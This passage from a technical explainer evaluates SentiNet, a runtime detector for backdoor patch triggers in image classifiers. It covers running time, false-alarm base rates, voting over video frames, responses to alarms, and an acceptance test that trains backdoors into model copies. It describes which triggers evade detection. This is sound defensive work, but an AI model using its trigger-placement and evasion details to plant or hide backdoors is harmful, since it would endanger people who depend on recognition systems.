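times: once on the input, once on each segment, and twice on each clean image for each of the $k+1$ masks. Grad-CAM can reuse the first run but needs a partial backward pass for each mask. With 360 segments, $k = 2$ and $N = 100$, the total is 961 runs, and 600 of them are on pasted images. At 16 images per 41 milliseconds, those 600 would take about 1.5 seconds. Chou and colleagues assumed that the time doesn't depend on the size of the batch, but this is true only until the batch is large enough to keep the whole card busy.

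Processing the segments takes less computation than 360 full runs because Chou and colleagues used a network layer that lets the program compute the early layers once for the whole image and reuse the result for every segment. Their timing breakdown doesn't list this step separately.

The parabola in the worked example never falls below 0.044, so a region that fools the model on at most 4 of the 100 clean images can't raise an alarm, whatever its average confidence. A program can paste the suspect region first and skip the inert pattern for such regions, which can save up to half of the runs on pasted images.

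At 2.5 seconds per image, a million images would occupy one card for 29 days. More cards would let the system process more images, but each answer would still take 2.5 seconds unless the cards shared the work on each image. A car at 50 km/h covers 35 metres in that time. Chou and colleagues considered the delay acceptable for face recognition but possibly impractical for driving.

Other runtime defences are much faster. *STRIP* (2019) reports that its image-blending detector adds about 6 milliseconds on small traffic-sign images. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) report in *Februus* that their trigger-removal method takes 6 to 30 milliseconds, and cite 100 milliseconds as an acceptable delay for self-driving systems. They also put SentiNet's time at about 23.3 seconds, nearly ten times the published total, without explaining where the figure comes from.

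Few papers on backdoor defences report running time, so a defender should measure it. Abad and colleagues recommend comparing it with that of the undefended model on the same hardware. *SCALE-UP* (2023) uses a protocol that suits a single camera. It submits one input at a time, batches all the altered copies of that input together, and averages the time over 1,000 runs. *IBD-PSC* (2024) assumes more favourable conditions, with every model loaded in advance and spread across several machines. For SentiNet, the times for the slowest 1% of inputs are also worth recording, because the number of segments varies from image to image.

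### Why not use a faster segmenter?

Selective search accounts for most of SentiNet's published running time. Object-detection networks are far faster, with YOLOv3 needing as little as 0.02 seconds per image. Chou and colleagues rejected these networks because an attacker can manipulate the segments they produce.

Their evidence is *AdVersarial* (2018), a study of ad blockers that Tramèr and Pellegrino co-wrote. It includes attacks on a YOLOv3 network trained to find ads in screenshots of web pages. In one test, the attacker made barely visible changes to the content below the ads, and the network missed the ads every time. An attacker's sticker might similarly influence segments elsewhere in a photograph. SentiNet could then propose the wrong classes and subtract the wrong regions.

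Bad segments would affect only the subtracted masks, so a defender could also save the two seconds by skipping class proposal and testing only the original mask. This would reduce the number of pasted images from 600 to 200. However, the cut-out would be larger wherever the heatmap spreads beyond the trigger, as it does on the trojaned face network, so a defender should try both versions on their model before deciding.

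Chou and colleagues also rejected sliding windows because only large windows save time, and those are more likely to contain several objects.

### How many alarms are real

On ImageNet, SentiNet caught 98.5% of the successful single-patch attacks and flagged 4.8% of clean images. If one input in 10,000 were a successful attack, a million inputs would contain 100 attacks, and SentiNet would raise about 98 true alarms and 48,000 false ones. An operator would have to check nearly 490 alarms for each attack found.

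If $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

Raising $t$ from 98.5% to 100% would add only one or two true alarms per million inputs. Lowering $f$ would have a much larger effect, as the table shows with $t$ held at 98.5%.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
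|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 48,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

If an operator can check about ten alarms per attack, the false positive rate has to be about 0.1%. For half of the alarms to be real, it has to be about 0.01%. The assumption about $t$ is optimistic, because a stricter limit also misses more attacks.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same argument about software that looks for intruders on computer networks. In its example, 20 of a million daily log records come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring alarms if most were false, even if they had time to check them all.

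The original tests of SentiNet can't establish rates this low, because each used at most 400 separate clean photographs. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ independent clean images, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about $3/n$. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean images with no false alarms, and showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000. At 2.5 seconds per image, the larger test would take 21 hours.

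A defender can also reduce false alarms by testing fewer images. At a door with face recognition, a wrong answer is dangerous mainly when the model identifies the person as someone allowed to enter. Suppose 20,000 of the million images get such an answer, including all 100 attacks. At the same 4.8% false positive rate, testing only these images produces about 955 false alarms, so 9% of alarms are real, and it takes 98% less computation. The defender has to measure the false positive rate on these images, since it may differ from the overall rate.

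An operator can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long network operators should wait, since acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. With SentiNet, an operator might act only after repeated alarms for the same class from the same place. Waiting is risky where a single successful attack does serious harm.

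### Voting over video frames

Video shows the same object in several frames, so SentiNet's results can be combined across them. In the test with the filmed banana, SentiNet flagged 9.8% of clean frames and 93.7% of frames with the patch. Chou and colleagues report that a majority vote over every ten frames would have given the right result throughout both videos.

If errors in different frames were independent, voting would be extremely effective. The chance that at least six of ten clean frames raise false alarms is

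$$\sum_{j=6}^{10}\binom{10}{j}(0.098)^j(0.902)^{10-j} \approx 0.00013,$$

or about one in 7,600. The same vote would catch 99.98% of attacks.

Successive frames are too alike for that, however. As a simple model, suppose that in a share $r$ of the groups all ten frames give the same result, and in the rest the errors are independent. The false positive rate of the vote is then

$$0.098r + 0.00013(1-r).$$

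If $r$ is 0.1, the rate is about 1%, roughly 75 times the rate under full independence. If $r$ is 0.5, the rate is 4.9%, and if $r$ is 1, voting does not reduce the rate at all.

The banana film is some evidence against strong dependence between frames. About 60 of its 610 clean frames raised false alarms, and if these had come in one long run, several votes would have raised false alarms too. But the film contains only 61 separate groups of ten frames, and even if those groups were independent, 61 votes without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. All the groups also show the same banana, so the result is weak evidence about other scenes.

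Voting is more useful when the frames differ. Frames taken a second apart by a moving camera vary more in angle and lighting than ten frames taken within a third of a second. There may be time to collect such frames at a door but not on a road. Testing ten frames also takes ten times as much computation as testing one. To measure how often voting raises false alarms, a defender should run it on many separate clean clips and count the clips that raise an alarm, instead of calculating a rate from single frames.

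### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to a flagged image is to reject it. This works where the system has a safe alternative, such as asking for a password when face recognition fails. But anyone with a working patch can then disrupt the service by causing rejections. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, point out that a car can't simply ignore a traffic sign, so it needs a corrected answer.

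A person can provide that answer by looking at the image, if there is time. At ten seconds per image, checking the 48,000 false alarms in the example would take 133 hours. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, checking all the alarms would take about three hours. The reviewer should see the suspect region and a few of the pasted images as well as the original, because a strange pattern that makes the model put a bus and a chair in the same class is easy to recognise.

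The third response, which Chou and colleagues suggested, is to cover the suspect region with the inert pattern and classify the image again. This gives an immediate answer, but covering can hide part of the real object. Doan and colleagues found that removing the region without filling the gap could reduce accuracy by up to 10%. When a generative network filled the gap, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.25% or less on four datasets, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points.

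Doan and colleagues repair every image, whereas SentiNet would cover the salient region only in images it flags. If it flags 4.8% of clean images and covering makes the model misclassify one in ten of those, overall accuracy falls by about 0.5 points. The loss could be greater, because the clean images that SentiNet flags tend to have a region that strongly influences the model, and this region may be the object itself. Covering also can't help with an attack that SentiNet fails to flag. Doan and colleagues reduced the success of a source-specific trigger from 98% to 15%, but only because their method repairs images without needing to detect the attack first.

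*Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) tested the method of Doan and colleagues with different heatmap thresholds. A higher threshold covers less of the image, which usually preserves more accuracy on clean images but lets more triggers through. If the model gives the same answer after the region is covered, either the mask missed part of the trigger or the original answer was correct, so a person should look at the image if possible.

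A newer alternative is to correct the model's internal values. Ahlers and colleagues treat the difference between the average values for flagged and clean images as the effect of the trigger, and subtract it from the values for each flagged image. Each correction takes 11 to 27 milliseconds on an A100 graphics card. One BadNets model correctly classified 23% of attacked images when they came first in the stream and 86% when they came tenth.

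The method depends on most flagged images being real attacks. When 20% of them were clean, accuracy on the tenth attacked image fell by about four points on average. In the example of one attack in 10,000 inputs, 99.8% of flagged images would be clean, so the subtraction would mostly reflect false alarms. For 80% of flagged images to be attacks, SentiNet's false positive rate would have to be about 0.0025%.

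### An acceptance test

Before relying on SentiNet, a defender can attack a copy of the model and see what the detector catches. The test has five steps.

1. Train backdoors into copies of the model, with a separate copy for each trigger. Useful sizes are 1%, 5%, 15% and 35% of the image, each in the centre and in a corner. In experiments by Doan and colleagues, altering 1% of the training images was enough for a success rate of 100%. The defender can use other labelled images if the original training data isn't available.
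2. Add one source-specific trigger that works on a single class. Doan and colleagues made one that worked on 50 of 170 people, with a success rate of up to 17.7% on everyone else. Such a trigger could fool about 41% of a balanced clean set, which makes it too easy to detect for this purpose.
3. Fix the false positive rate on clean images that played no part in pasting or fitting the curve, then measure it on another separate set. Do this for the model in use as well as for each copy, because retraining changes the scores.
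4. For each trigger, record how many images the defender stamped, how many attacks worked and how many SentiNet caught, with a 95% interval. For example, 190 out of 200 gives an interval of 91% to 97%.
5. Repeat the test after any change to the model or camera, including changes in cropping, resizing or image compression.

Running SentiNet on 200 attack images for each of eight ordinary triggers takes a little over an hour at 2.5 seconds per image. The clean images will take longer if the target rate is low. Abad and colleagues recommend including both simple and difficult attacks, since some defences handle difficult attacks but fail on simple ones.

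| Result | What it probably means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger seldom changes the model's prediction | The backdoor didn't take hold, so the detection rate means little | Retrain the copy |
| SentiNet misses small triggers | The heatmap is too coarse or misses the trigger | Test the true outline, then try a finer layer or another heatmap method |
| SentiNet misses only the largest triggers | They look like ordinary large objects to the overlay test | Record the size limit and use another check for large patterns |
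| Detection depends on position | The program moves the region, or the trigger spans several heatmap cells | Compare the coordinates before and after pasting |
| SentiNet misses the source-specific trigger | The trigger works on too few clean images | Add a detector that examines the model's internal values |
| False alarms exceed the target on new clean images | The calibration images are too few or too different | Collect images from the live camera, check them and recalibrate |
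| False alarms cluster in one class | Similar classes, large objects or the inert pattern may be responsible | Examine that class and try another pattern |

If the camera changes, the defender can keep the backdoored copies but needs new images for every other part of the test. The defender also needs new copies if the model's weights change, since the old ones no longer represent the model in use.
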